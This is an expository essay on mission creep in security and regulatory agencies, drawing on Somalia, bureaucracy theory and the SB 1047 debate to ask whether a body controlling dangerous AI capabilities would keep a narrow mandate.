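# Mission creep in security agencies, and whether the mandate of an AI custodian would widen

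## What a narrow mandate is and how an agency outgrows it

Mission creep is the growth of an agency's work beyond its original purpose. The term first appeared in print in 1993, in reporting on a military operation, and critics have since applied it to police forces, counter-terrorism centres and the International Monetary Fund. Security agencies are a natural place to look for it because governments often set them up to deal with one danger and find them dealing with many some years later.

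Proposals for controlling advanced AI have made mission creep newly relevant. If a government or a group of states created a body to control only the most dangerous AI capabilities, would it still be doing only that twenty years later? No body with that kind of control exists yet, so the evidence has to come from older agencies that began with similarly narrow mandates. Some terms need defining first, because many disputes about mission creep are about what the original mission was.

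### The limits in a mandate

An agency's mandate is its legal authority to act. The agency's principal is whoever assigns its task and can change that task, such as a legislature, a president or a group of member states. A narrow mandate limits the agency's authority to a stated danger, a list of items or a class of people, and often also restricts its tools.

A limit on purpose sets what the agency may try to achieve. The US troops who landed in Somalia in December 1992, for instance, were there to get food past armed gangs to starving people. A limit on items lists the things the agency may act on, so a customs office may refuse a licence only for goods on a published list. A limit on persons sets whom the agency may act against. A listening service might be allowed to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad but not those of citizens at home. A limit on tools sets which powers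 the agency may use, so a factory inspector might be allowed to enter and take samples but not to arrest anyone.

Designers of new bodies usually combine several of these. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by three of OpenAI's leaders, sketches an international authority to reduce existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or its long-term future. The authority would cover only projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. Its tools would include inspections, audits, safety tests and restrictions on deployment, though the list is left open with an "etc." *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a limit of persons. It argues that international rules can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies because training the most advanced systems takes such large, visible and expensive infrastructure.

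The four limits probably weaken at different rates. A limit by purpose depends on somebody deciding what serves that purpose, and they can interpret it more broadly the next year. A list is easy to check against, but it becomes outdated as the goods change, so there is always a reason to add to it. A limit to ten companies lasts only as long as ten companies dominate the field.

### Somalia and the word "creep"

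The phrase "mission creep" first appeared in 1993 in Jim Hoagland's Washington Post columns, one of which used it to warn about Somalia. *The Effort to Save Somalia* (Poole, 2005), an official history for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, traces what happened there. President George H. W. Bush sent troops to protect famine relief. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, also wanted them to disarm the factions throughout the country, but the American generals refused. By May 1993, when a UN force took over, food was getting through and starvation had almost stopped.

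In June, militiamen of the warlord Mohammed Farah Aideed killed twenty-four Pakistani peacekeepers. The Security Council responded with Resolution 837, which authorised "all necessary measures" to arrest those responsible. The UN's envoy then issued a warrant for Aideed and offered a reward. In August, after mines killed four American soldiers, the United States sent a special operations task force of 440 to catch him. When the senior US diplomat in Mogadishu asked in September for a wider hunt and a sweep of the city, General Joseph Hoar, who commanded US forces in the region, objected that this carried a "potential for additional mission creep". Eighteen American soldiers died in a battle on 3 October, and the White House decided to withdraw.

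A year later the Los Angeles Times' *Haiti Clashes Raise ‘Mission Creep’ Fear* (1994) described mission creep as an "unconscious expansion" of the troops' role, with Somalia as the model. That description only partly fits Somalia. Policy there did drift, and Poole describes deputies who made it in small steps and seldom looked beyond the next tactic. But a formal vote on a written text drew the United States into the civil war, and General Hoar and General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had argued for months against hunting Aideed before they reluctantly agreed.

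The two sides disagreed about whether the mission had grown. Hoar saw a gap between what the UN had originally resolved to do and what the administration now announced. The diplomat, Robert Gosende, replied that officials in Washington had approved every detail of the earlier resolution, and that Hoar's own staff had been happy to give the UN jobs such as building a police force. Poole concludes that what Hoar called creep depended on how people defined the mission at the time. Any claim that an agency has outgrown its mandate therefore needs a fixed starting point. The founding text is the obvious one, although its drafters may have disagreed about what it meant.

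### Change that nobody discusses

Scholars of surveillance and data protection use a related term, function creep, when a system acquires uses beyond its original ones. They used the term for years without analysing it. Koops (2021) set out to fix this in *The concept of function creep*, which defines the term as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The important word is "imperceptibly", because systems change all the time and people call much of the change innovation. For Koops, a change is creep when it alters the character of the system but those involved fail to acknowledge this, and so never hold the debate that the change deserves.

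A company might install a gate system to control which workers may enter its grounds, then start using it to record attendance and, during an epidemic, to check whether workers wear masks and keep their distance. Each addition requires only modest engineering, but by the end the employer is using an entry system to supervise its workers, perhaps without anyone having asked whether it should.

*Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz's essay for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that Koops makes creep look too exceptional. In Kornweitz's view, engineers build such software to be repurposed, so new uses are normal, and a new use can matter before anyone has changed a line of code. The essay gives the example of the World Food Programme, the UN's food-aid agency, which announced a partnership with Palantir, a data company with ties to US intelligence.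 Red Crescent workers in Syria, who had helped collect aid recipients' biometric data, then feared reprisals from the Assad government. The programme said Palantir had no access to those data, but the possibility of access was enough to put people in danger.

Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who holds that the methods of targeted marketing and of tracking terrorists are so similar that repurposing is "all but irresistible". Bøge and Lauritsen, in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, are wary of accounts in which technology spreads by a logic of its own, and point to earlier work that traces creep to the creativity of users. The disagreement matters for policy. If users drive the repurposing, rules, audits and penalties aimed at them might stop it. If the data and tools themselves create the temptation,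 the only safe course may be never to assemble them. Cases like the gate and the food-aid database cannot settle this, because they are all systems whose use expanded, and they don't show how many others kept to their original purpose.

Koops wrote about data processing, but the idea also applies to security agencies. In *Borderwork creep in West Africa’s Sahel*, Frowd uses it to describe how border management, driven largely by European money and concerns, has expanded into new places and policy areas over fifteen years. The part that applies best is Koops's test of whether anyone recognised the change as a change and argued about it.

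### Three routes

A mandate widens by law when a legislature, a treaty body or a head of government formally adds tasks or powers. Resolution 837 is an example.

A mandate widens by interpretation when the agency or its superiors, sometimes with a court's help, read the same words to cover more. Lawyers who study the European Union call something similar "competence creep", the growth of the Union's powers at the expense of its member states. According to Garben (2017), this growth can also happen outside legislation. The EU's Court can constrain what states do by applying broad prohibitions on barriers to free movement, and the Union can use non-binding guidance, financial incentives and the coordination of national policies.

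A mandate widens by use when someone turns data, tools or staff gathered for one purpose to another, as the company with the gate did. European data protection law tries to prevent this through the principle of purpose limitation, which requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process them further in incompatible ways. But as Kornweitz notes, the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies let them override the principle in the name of national security. The routes can therefore reinforce each other, as when loose wording in one statute makes it lawful to reuse data collected under a much tighter one.

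The routes are worth distinguishing because they differ in whether the principal has to consent. When a parliament votes to give an agency a second task, it leaves a dated text and a record of who voted for it. Voters can punish those members, and a later parliament can repeal the law. An agency that grows this way may simply be doing what the public wants. A mandate can also widen through interpretation or use without any such choice, and the principal may learn of it years later or never.

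However, a mandate can be formally changed without much thought. Poole records that Powell and his deputy gave advice on the wording of Resolution 837, but neither saw the final text or knew that the White House had approved it. A court that reinterprets a statute after months of public argument may well scrutinize the change more closely than the Security Council did in June 1993. The way a mandate changes also doesn't show who wanted the change. It might have been an agency seeking growth, an elected leader with a problem to hand off, or nobody in particular, if careless drafting allowed it.

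### The AI custodian

An AI custodian is a body that has exclusive control over the most dangerous AI capabilities, or the power to restrict them, but no authority over other AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an institution that alone could develop advanced AI. A worldwide moratorium would bind everyone else, but narrow, specialised systems would remain unrestricted. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed that a coalition led by the United States and China stop all development of advanced AI until it is safe.

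One argument for a custodian comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. They hold that nobody knows how to make an AI much smarter than humans reliably share human aims, and that a failure could be irreversible. A developer who stops alone achieves little, because others carry on. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would hold for perhaps a couple of years. On this argument, the restriction has to bind everyone, and someone has to check that they comply. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) arrives at a monopoly for a different reason. A sole developer of AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially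 all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, could slow down at the dangerous moments because no rival would be close behind.

Interest in some kind of limits on AI has spread well beyond research institutes. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay calling for a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. In September, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog, urged governments to treat AI as they have treated nuclear weapons and infectious disease. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI labs to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. An agreement among labs would still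 fall short of a body with legal powers.

Supporters promise a narrow mandate partly to win consent. OpenAI's 2023 sketch has a section headed "What's not in scope", which would exempt companies and open-source projects below the threshold from licences and audits. Elsewhere it lets individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. The sketch also argues that applying the same standards to much weaker systems would take attention away from the strongest. Another motive is fear of the custodian itself. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement opens some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think it opens fewer than the present course does, and Forethought lists the concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of centralising development. A body with this much power is easier to accept if it has authority over only a few things. If that limit is likely to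 give way, people are being asked to accept a narrower body than the one they would probably get.

### Separability

Whether a custodian could stay narrow depends in part on separability, the degree to which dangerous AI capabilities can be isolated from ordinary ones. If separability is high, an engineer could remove or lock away a model's ability to help design a pathogen and leave its ability to teach biology intact. If it is low, the two abilities draw on the same knowledge and skill, so whoever controls the dangerous part also controls much of the useful part. Current proposals mostly avoid the problem by using a stand-in for dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>.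 They acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous capabilities. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk in favour of such a treaty, also acknowledged how hard it is to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. High separability would make a narrow custodian possible but would not by itself keep it narrow, since a principal can always give a second task to a body that is good at its first.

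### Predicting and judging

Koops calls the word "creep" pejorative and lists its overtones, among them slowness, stealth and uncanniness. Someone who says that an agency's mission has crept is therefore usually condemning the change as well as describing it. The claim that a custodian's mandate will widen is a prediction, which the history of other agencies can make more or less likely. Whether the widening would be bad is a separate judgement that depends on what the custodian adds to its mandate, who agreed to it and what would have happened otherwise.

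Training thresholds show how a custodian's coverage can widen while its purpose stays the same. As algorithms improve, a model trained with a given amount of computing power becomes more capable, so a fixed threshold lets increasingly capable systems through. A custodian would have to lower the threshold to keep guarding against the same danger, and would then cover more projects and more people. The treaty that Forethought drafted would let member countries move the threshold without a new treaty, by a vote within the body weighted by their shares in it. People could disagree about whether lowering the threshold was mission creep or part of the custodian's job, and still agree beforehand that it was likely to happen.

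## The case that security agencies expand by default

According to one explanation, mission creep can happen without anyone choosing it. Officials gain when their agency grows, the politicians above them can't easily tell how much of its work is worth having, and agencies keep some of the new powers they gain in each emergency. On this view, a mandate widens unless someone works to prevent it. The best-known formal versions come from two economists with ties to US defence research in the 1960s. They wrote about all kinds of public agencies, and more about budgets than legal authority, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to a narrow mandate.

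### Officials and their territory

In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), Downs built a theory of agencies from the motives of the people who work in them. He had set out its main claims in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), written while he was advising the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military. He assumed that officials act in their own interest at least some of the time. Climbers want power, income and prestige, which they can get by winning promotion or making their present post more important. Conservers want security and convenience, so they dislike change. Zealots serve a narrow cause, as Billy Mitchell served military aviation, while advocates fight for their whole organisation and statesmen for society at large. Borins points out that only five of the nine motives Downs listed are purely selfish, correcting an obituary of Downs which reported that self-interest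 governed all five types of official.

Downs argued that every bureau tries to defend and expand a "territory" of policy around its function. The borders are never clear, because the work of one bureau depends on decisions in others. Downs thought the resulting fights were often rational. A bureau that controls related decisions faces fewer surprises, so its leaders may push outwards just to protect the job they already have. As bureaus age, they become more efficient, write more rules, care more about preserving themselves and take on more functions, and they rarely cease to exist.

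Downs also described how officials interpret orders in favour of themselves, their section or their cause as they pass them down. These distortions can add up over many levels. The agency's mandate then widens through interpretation without any lawyer having given an opinion, and the people at the top may not know.

The theory also describes limits on expansion. Conservers resist new work, rules become rigid and slow change, and some bureaus keep their policies too narrow because they want to avoid conflict with a neighbouring bureau. *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (Dunleavy, 1985) contrasts this theory with the field's other founding work, by William Niskanen. Downs holds that officials' appetite for budget has a limit, while Niskanen holds that only outside constraints stop it.

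### Niskanen's model in numbers

Niskanen, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, published his model in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and expanded it in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. In the model, the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, because salary, perquisites, reputation, power and patronage all rise with it. The bureau offers its sponsor, usually a legislature, a whole programme for a single budget instead of selling its work by the unit, and the sponsor can only accept or refuse. The sponsor knows what the programme is worth but not what it costs to produce, and accepts any offer that leaves it no worse off. The bureau must deliver what it promised, so the budget has to cover the cost.

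Suppose a legislature funds a bureau to inspect cargo. The legislature values Q units of inspection at 100Q − Q², so the first units are worth almost 100 each and later units are worth less. Each unit costs 60.

| Units (Q) | Benefit (100Q − Q²) | Cost (60Q) | Surplus | Approximate value of one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 600 | 300 | 80 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 | 60 |
| 30 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 300 | 40 |
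| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 20 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 3,000 | −500 | 0 |

The legislature would do best with 20 inspections, where the value of one more, 100 − 2Q, has fallen to its cost of 60. The surplus there is 400. But the bureau's head wants a large budget, and the legislature will pay up to the full benefit, 100Q − Q². That benefit peaks at 2,500 for 50 inspections, which would cost 3,000. The largest programme that covers its costs is 40 inspections, where the benefit and the cost, 60Q, are both 2,400 and no surplus is left. The bureau wastes nothing in the ordinary sense, since it carries out each inspection as cheaply as possible, but the last ones cost 60 each and are worth about 20.

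With a unit cost of 40, by contrast, the bureau could cover the cost of 60 units but stops at 50, because the legislature's total payment would fall beyond that point. It then collects 2,500 for work that costs 2,000. Niskanen called the difference "fat" and warned that an analyst looking for it should expect no help from the bureau. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the legislature doesn't ask for a smaller programme because the bureau exaggerates what any smaller programme would cost.

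This example is about oversupplying one service, whereas mission creep means adding new ones. But at 40 units the bureau has used up everything the legislature will pay for inspections. To grow further, its head must either convince the legislature that inspections are worth more or find a second task with a surplus of its own. Niskanen predicted that bureaucrats would spend much of their time promoting their services, with support from their suppliers. The search for a second task is an inference from his model. If that inference is right, the pressure to widen a narrow mandate is greatest once the agency has done about as much of its original job as anyone will fund.

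### What the critics changed

Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger objected in 1974 that the head of a bureau can't enjoy the whole budget, since most of it is spent on the work. Officials can enjoy only the discretionary budget, which is the gap between the money they receive and the lowest cost of what they promised. In the cargo example, that gap is at most 40Q − Q², which is largest at 20 units. The bureau would then carry out the efficient number of inspections, ask for 1,600, spend 1,200 on the work and keep 400 for extra staff, equipment and comfort. The bureau would still cost too much, but its head would no longer have a reason to carry out too many inspections.

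Niskanen largely accepted this. Weimer (2013), in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, recalls that Niskanen was troubled in his seminars because his model usually predicted technically efficient bureaus, and that in 1975 he rebuilt it so that officials valued both output and slack. Civil service rules stop officials from taking the slack as income, so they take it in other ways, such as an easier job. Niskanen (1996), in *A Reassessment*, called his original theory incomplete and in a significant sense wrong. He also dropped the assumption that the sponsor is passive. He now thought that legislative committees seek out information and bargain hard, but for their own members' benefit, and that they tend to share the surplus with the bureau rather than eliminate it.

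Niskanen suspected that he had made the mistake partly because his years as a defence analyst had skewed his view. Military officers can rise only within their own service, so they have a stronger reason to want it to grow than civilian officials who can move to another department. If that is correct, his original model fits some security agencies better than it fits the rest of government.

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, challenged the budget-maximising model by looking at incentives within the bureau. A bigger budget benefits everyone there, but senior officials do most of the work of winning it, and the new money goes disproportionately to junior posts. Senior officials would often rather turn the bureau into a small unit close to power and hand the routine work to somebody else, which Dunleavy called bureau-shaping. *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* (Dollery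 and Hamburger, 1995) explains that he expected budget-maximising mainly where an agency spends most of its money on its own operations. Regulators are in that group, and an AI custodian with its own inspectors and laboratories probably would be too.

The evidence for all of these models is weaker than their fame suggests. André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected two decades of tests in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), and Weimer calls the record mixed, partly because every test depends on assumptions about how closely sponsors watch bureaus. In the same volume, Kiewiet's *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (1991) cites an estimate that rising public demand accounts for only about half of the growth of the public sector. Niskanen's model could explain some of the other half, but so could many other explanations. Niskanen himself cited research in which officials' pay depended only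 weakly on the size and growth of their bureau's budget. *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002) reported that senior US officials wanted less spending than the public did, even in their own departments' fields.

Dollery and Hamburger tested Niskanen's and Dunleavy's models on the Australian federal government between 1982–83 and 1991–92. Of 142 bureaus, 46 had closed by the end. Total staff fell from about 248,000 to 230,000, although average staff in the surviving bureaus, leaving out the largest and smallest, rose by 17 per cent, which is consistent with the steady growth Niskanen predicted. Defence, intelligence and foreign affairs, where his model ought to work best, lost 19 per cent of their staff, mostly in defence, while regulators and tax bodies grew by half. Dunleavy's distinction between types of budget didn't predict which bureaus grew. Dollery and Hamburger thought the pattern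 better fitted a centre-left government moving money to its own priorities. Agencies may well tend to grow, then, but a principal with other priorities can still override that tendency.

### Crises and the ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs explains the growth of American government as a ratchet, in which growth comes in jumps. Lanke (2014) quotes its five stages: normality before the crisis, expansion, maturity, retrenchment, and a new normality. According to a statement of the argument from the Independent Institute, a think tank, the pattern counts as a ratchet only if government shrinks a long way after the crisis but still ends up larger than it would have been had it kept growing at its old rate.

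Suppose an agency's powers score 100 today and would reach 110 in ten years without a crisis. A crisis raises them to 180, and legislators then cut them to 130 by the tenth year. The legislators can fairly say they repealed more than half of the increase, but the agency's powers are still 20 points higher than they would have been without the crisis. An observer who looks only at the repeal would see restraint and miss the lasting increase.

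The Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* attributes the ratchet to opportunists inside and outside government, who play different roles at each phase. This fits Niskanen's remark that a bureau and its suppliers often have the main interest in continuing it. A temporary power creates jobs for the staff who exercise it and work for the contractors who serve them, and both groups will be present when the power comes up for renewal. The people who would gain from its repeal are usually more numerous but less organised.

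Higgs was explaining the size of a whole government, and even there people dispute the evidence. In an exchange on Econlib (2014), Tyler Cowen offered Sweden as a counterexample because it built a large state while staying out of both world wars. The reply was that Sweden experienced the crises even though it didn't fight, and that its figures show partial retrenchment after 1945. Headcounts don't settle much either. The Independent Institute's introduction to a later symposium on Higgs puts US federal employment at 1.9 million in January 1950 and 3 million in June 2024, but the population more than doubled, so federal employment per person fell. Legal powers can also grow without any growth in staff, and they matter more than staff numbers for a narrow mandate.

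### Experts and their rules

An agency's mandate could also widen without anyone in the agency wanting power or money. In *Rules for the World* (2004), the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore attribute the expansion of international organisations to the authority of their staff. Governments create these bodies but then defer to their officials, because the officials have expert knowledge and follow impersonal rules. Those officials decide what counts as a problem, and how they define it suggests the remedy.

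The International Monetary Fund, for example, lends to countries that have trouble paying for what they buy abroad. Its economists came to trace this trouble to domestic credit and government spending, so the Fund attached conditions on both to its loans. When programmes failed, the staff tended to conclude that they had looked at too little of the economy. The UN's refugee agency began with a definition of refugees limited to events before 1951. Its officials began helping people in later emergencies too, and a 1967 treaty removed the date limit.

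Freezing such an organisation's budget or replacing its ambitious managers would not change how its experts reason. Staff of an AI custodian who had to prevent one dangerous capability could soon work out that it depends on chips, training data and published research, and could sensibly ask to control each. But Barnett and Finnemore worked from a few cases, which can show how expertise widens a mandate but not how often. In one of their cases expertise had the opposite effect. UN officials who had learned that peacekeepers must stay neutral saw intervention in the 1994 Rwandan genocide as outside their role.

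### Why security work may add to the pressure

Law & Liberty's *When They're Too Good at Their Job*, an essay that discusses Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance, describes an imbalance in blame. A successful attack can be disastrous for an agency and for the careers of its staff, while the burdens of prevention fall largely on other people. Suppose a surveillance programme would prevent 10 units of expected harm to the public but cause 50 units of harm through lost privacy. If officials feel all of the 10 but only a tenth of the 50, they see a benefit of 10 against a harm of 5, so the programme looks worthwhile to them. Elected politicians also fear blame for an attack, so they correct this less than they might. But the same fear can make officials refuse a task at which they expect to fail.

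Experience may not correct the mistake either. When no attack comes, the agency can credit the programme, and critics will struggle to show that none would have come without it. Overreach is much harder to notice than a bombing, since people seldom find out that an official has read their records.

Secrecy weakens outside checks. Legislators can't oversee a programme they have never heard of, and they rely on the agency for facts about the programmes they do know. In other fields, companies and interest groups supply rival information, but few outsiders have any on national security. The US court that approves intelligence surveillance hears only the government's lawyers. From 1979 to 2012, according to Law & Liberty, it rejected 11 of 32,093 requests, or about one in 2,900. That rate is very low, though it probably understates the court's scrutiny, since judges can send a request back for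 changes and lawyers learn not to file hopeless ones.

This makes Niskanen's problem worse. In his model, the sponsor doesn't know the agency's costs but does know what the service is worth. In security work, the agency also supplies much of the evidence about that worth. If a classified briefing raises the legislature's valuation of cargo inspections from 100Q − Q² to 110Q − Q², the efficient number rises from 20 to 25, and the number the agency can get funded rises from 40 to 50. Even an honest briefing may have this effect, because people who spend their careers on one danger are likely to consider it serious.

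### An idle regulator of AI models

In 2024, the US policy analyst Dean Ball applied this kind of reasoning to AI in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. His example was SB 1047, a bill by the Californian state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to certify to a new office, the Frontier Model Division, that they had guarded against catastrophes such as biological attacks or cyberattacks that do $500 million of damage. Ball assumed that AI will threaten the interests of well-connected groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers within ten or twenty years, and that regulators respond to political pressure.

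In his story, the division's staff start out bored. If AI catastrophes start happening, the FBI and other agencies will step in, and the division may have less to do than its founders imagined. If there are no catastrophes, the staff have paperwork to file and no power to approve or refuse a model. They work for a new agency and want to prove its value.

Meanwhile, parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, or move them to cheaper private schools that use it. Public schools lose pupils, which alarms the teachers' unions. Ball expects large general models to beat specialised ones, so the models used for teaching are probably the ones the division already oversees. Legislators and unions start asking the division whether the models are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum, and what happens when a child asks how to make a bomb. The division has no authority over most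 of this, but it has the expertise, and its budget may depend on being helpful.

So the staff go back to the safety certificates. The bill asked developers for reasonable assurance that a model wasn't dangerous, and an official who wants to find an assurance inadequate can probably do so. The division sends a stern letter, then demands records and perhaps sues. Its mandate has now widened by interpretation, and at the next session grateful legislators widen it by law and give the division more staff.

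Ball also saw a quicker way for the division to expand, through the bill's definitions. A newly trained model fell under the division only if it cost at least $100 million. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often for a particular use. The draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuned versions of covered models, only a threshold of computing power that the division could change at will. Ball saw no reason why the division couldn't, without another vote by legislators, set separate thresholds for separate industries, or one low enough to catch nearly every model relevant to education or legal services.

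This part of the argument is the most persuasive because it relies on a power in the text rather than a forecast of anyone's behaviour. The longer story owes less to Niskanen than it seems to. The division's staff want to look useful, but the unions and legislators bring the new task, and the legislators provide the reward. The division matters mainly because it already exists and has power over the models in dispute. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts even more weight on outside pressure, calling a central regulator a potential "legal chokepoint" through which any threatened profession could lobby to slow AI down. He proposes that competing private bodies certify developers under government supervision. The same paper criticises Congress for underfunding the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, despite support from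 both parties. That underfunding is hard to reconcile with Niskanen's model of a bureau.

### The replies

A commenter on Hyperdimensional shared all of Ball's worries but drew the opposite conclusion. The commenter argued that AI will cause a scandal sooner or later. If a narrow regulator exists, it will adjust a little to show that it is acting. If none exists, politicians will write a new law during the panic, and that law will probably be broader and subject to the same bad incentives. Ball called this a reasonable concern, but thought that industry and analysts could get ahead of such scandals by cheaper means than a permanent agency. They disagree about what would happen without the regulator, which Ball's original story leaves out. Higgs's ratchet partly supports the commenter, since Higgs argues that governments acquire their broadest powers in a crisis.

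Another reader objected that pressure runs in both directions. Technology companies can lobby as well as teachers can, and might ensure that the division did nothing. Ball agreed that companies might capture it, especially as their fees would pay its staff, and considered that risk equally serious. It differs from mission creep, though, because a captured custodian might keep to its narrow mandate on paper and do little to carry it out.

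A supporter of the bill accepted the whole forecast and still wanted the regulator. The supporter agreed that if no catastrophe was coming, such laws would do harm by slowing useful technology, but thought that protection against a possible catastrophe justified the harm. Another reader compared the division to an army, which countries don't disband just because nobody has invaded lately. Ball had no argument that could persuade someone who already expected these harms, though he pointed out that many of the bill's backers, probably including Wiener, expected little or no harm. When asked whether a very detailed list of triggers would help, he said that narrow interventions belonged with the state's attorney general. He was worried about a staff whose only job was to regulate advanced models.

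Defenders of the bill could also point out that it covered harms such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, which a court would be unlikely to find in a biased history lesson. But the bill's definition of harm ended with a catch-all clause for other grave harms of comparable severity, and a regulator can change what companies do by sending letters, without going to court.

Neither forecast has been tested, because legislators removed the division from the bill before passing it. They also added a $10 million floor for fine-tuned models, though a new board would have had a say in later changes to the thresholds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was, in effect, that the mandate was too narrow, since it covered only the largest models and ignored whether anyone was using them in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which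 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office and protect whistleblowers. It created no dedicated regulator of AI models. Two weeks after that he signed a law on companion chatbots, which followed the suicides of teenagers who had confided in such programs. Public alarm did lead to new regulation there, much as Ball's reader had expected, but through a separate statute. Nobody can know whether a Frontier Model Division would have made that law unnecessary or taken on the job itself.

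## The case that agencies avoid new tasks and elected leaders do the widening

The bored regulators in Ball's story welcome any work that legislators bring them. James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist who studied police forces and federal agencies, thought most agency heads were choosier and often turned down tasks that Niskanen's budget-maximisers would accept. If he was right, much of the pressure to widen a mandate must come from the principal.

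### Why an agency head might refuse

Wilson advised the FBI's director in the 1970s and drew on the experience in *The Investigators* (1978), which compares the bureau with the Drug Enforcement Administration. The New York Sun's *James Q. Wilson Offers Warning On Mueller & Co* quotes the book's main claim about motives, that public executives want autonomy more than large budgets, new powers or extra employees. Autonomy here means freedom from the groups entitled to constrain the agency. An agency gains it by earning so much goodwill that attacking it hurts its critics. A new task can bring money and still reduce autonomy, because it may also bring new overseers, a rival with a claim to the same work and more ways to fail in public.

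In *Bureaucracy* (1989), Wilson turned this into rules for an executive who wants to protect an agency's turf. The executive should look for tasks that nobody else performs and fight any organisation that tries to take over the agency's existing ones. But the executive should avoid tasks far from the agency's central mission, joint ventures, and work that would divide the agency's supporters or make it enemies. The last rule is to avoid "learned vulnerabilities", the kinds of work that have brought the agency trouble before. These rules still make an unclaimed task close to the central mission attractive, so the theory predicts selective expansion.

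Some of Wilson's examples seem to contradict the idea that agencies want bigger budgets. In a review of the book, the policy consultant davekasten cites the Agriculture Department, which tried to give away the food stamp programme even though it made up two-thirds of the department's budget. The armed services accepted smaller budgets in return for less oversight by the Pentagon. Staff at the Social Security Administration had cheered longer working hours when their job was getting pension cheques to the elderly, but they hated having to judge who was disabled enough for a benefit. They missed deadlines, morale collapsed and the agency fought with Congress for years, but it still had to do the work.

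Wilson also cited J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI from 1924 until his death in 1972 and kept it out of narcotics and, for many years, organised crime. The bureau could close a kidnapping case by making an arrest and rescuing the child, but it could never show that it had solved the drug problem, because no number of arrests would end the trade. Narcotics agents also work undercover around large amounts of cash, and Kirkus Reviews' *The Investigators* mentions that Hoover wanted to keep his men from temptation. Time's *The Fight Over the Future of the FBI*, written soon after his death, called the bureau's reluctance over organised crime inexplicable, but Wilson's theory offers an explanation.

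By Time's account, Hoover left the FBI with 8,500 agents, files on some six million Americans and jurisdiction over nearly every federal crime except narcotics and tax violations. But he declined work that threatened the bureau's reputation, and he had enough standing in Washington to avoid being overruled. His successors had less standing, or objected less to such work. In 1982 the attorney general gave the FBI joint responsibility for drug cases.

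Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, had noticed a similar pattern in the armed forces and the foreign service. His *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* calls the dominant group's view of what an organisation is for its "essence". An organisation's leaders fight hardest for work that belongs to the essence, are often indifferent to the rest, and may try to push out a growing function that would bring in people with different skills and loyalties. After the Second World War, for example, Army leaders supported a separate air force, partly because they feared that flyers would otherwise come to dominate the Army. Halperin's idea adds to Wilson's because an essence can change. If weapons scientists dominated an AI custodian, they might regard tracking chip sales as a distraction, but later leaders recruited from customs and intelligence might regard it as the real job.

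*Getting Down to Details*, Reason's review of *Bureaucracy*, objected that economists' theories describe the general relation between governments and bureaus and were never meant to predict how one bureau behaves. Examples of reluctant agencies can't refute a claim about the average. The objection is fair, but it makes the theories less useful for judging an AI custodian, which would be a single body with an unusual task.

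### Why leaders choose an existing agency

In his 1975 essay *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, Wilson had already rejected the idea that bureaus grow by some inner dynamic. He pointed out that the US Army shrank from over eight million men to half a million after the Second World War. It had 174 manoeuvre battalions in 1965, 217 at the height of the Vietnam War in 1969 and 138 in 1972. Presidents made those decisions, and the generals had to accept them.

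The same essay gives an example closer to mission creep, though from outside security. After the American Civil War, the Pension Office paid Union veterans disabled by their military service and the widows of the dead. In 1879 Congress backdated the pensions to the day each man left the army. In 1890 it dropped the requirement that the disability be related to the war. When officials found that someone didn't qualify, legislators could pass a special act granting that person a pension. By 1891 the Office had more than 6,000 officials, and its head called it the largest executive bureau in the world. The officials struggled to keep fraud down, while Congress, whose voters included many veterans, kept widening the limit on which persons qualified.

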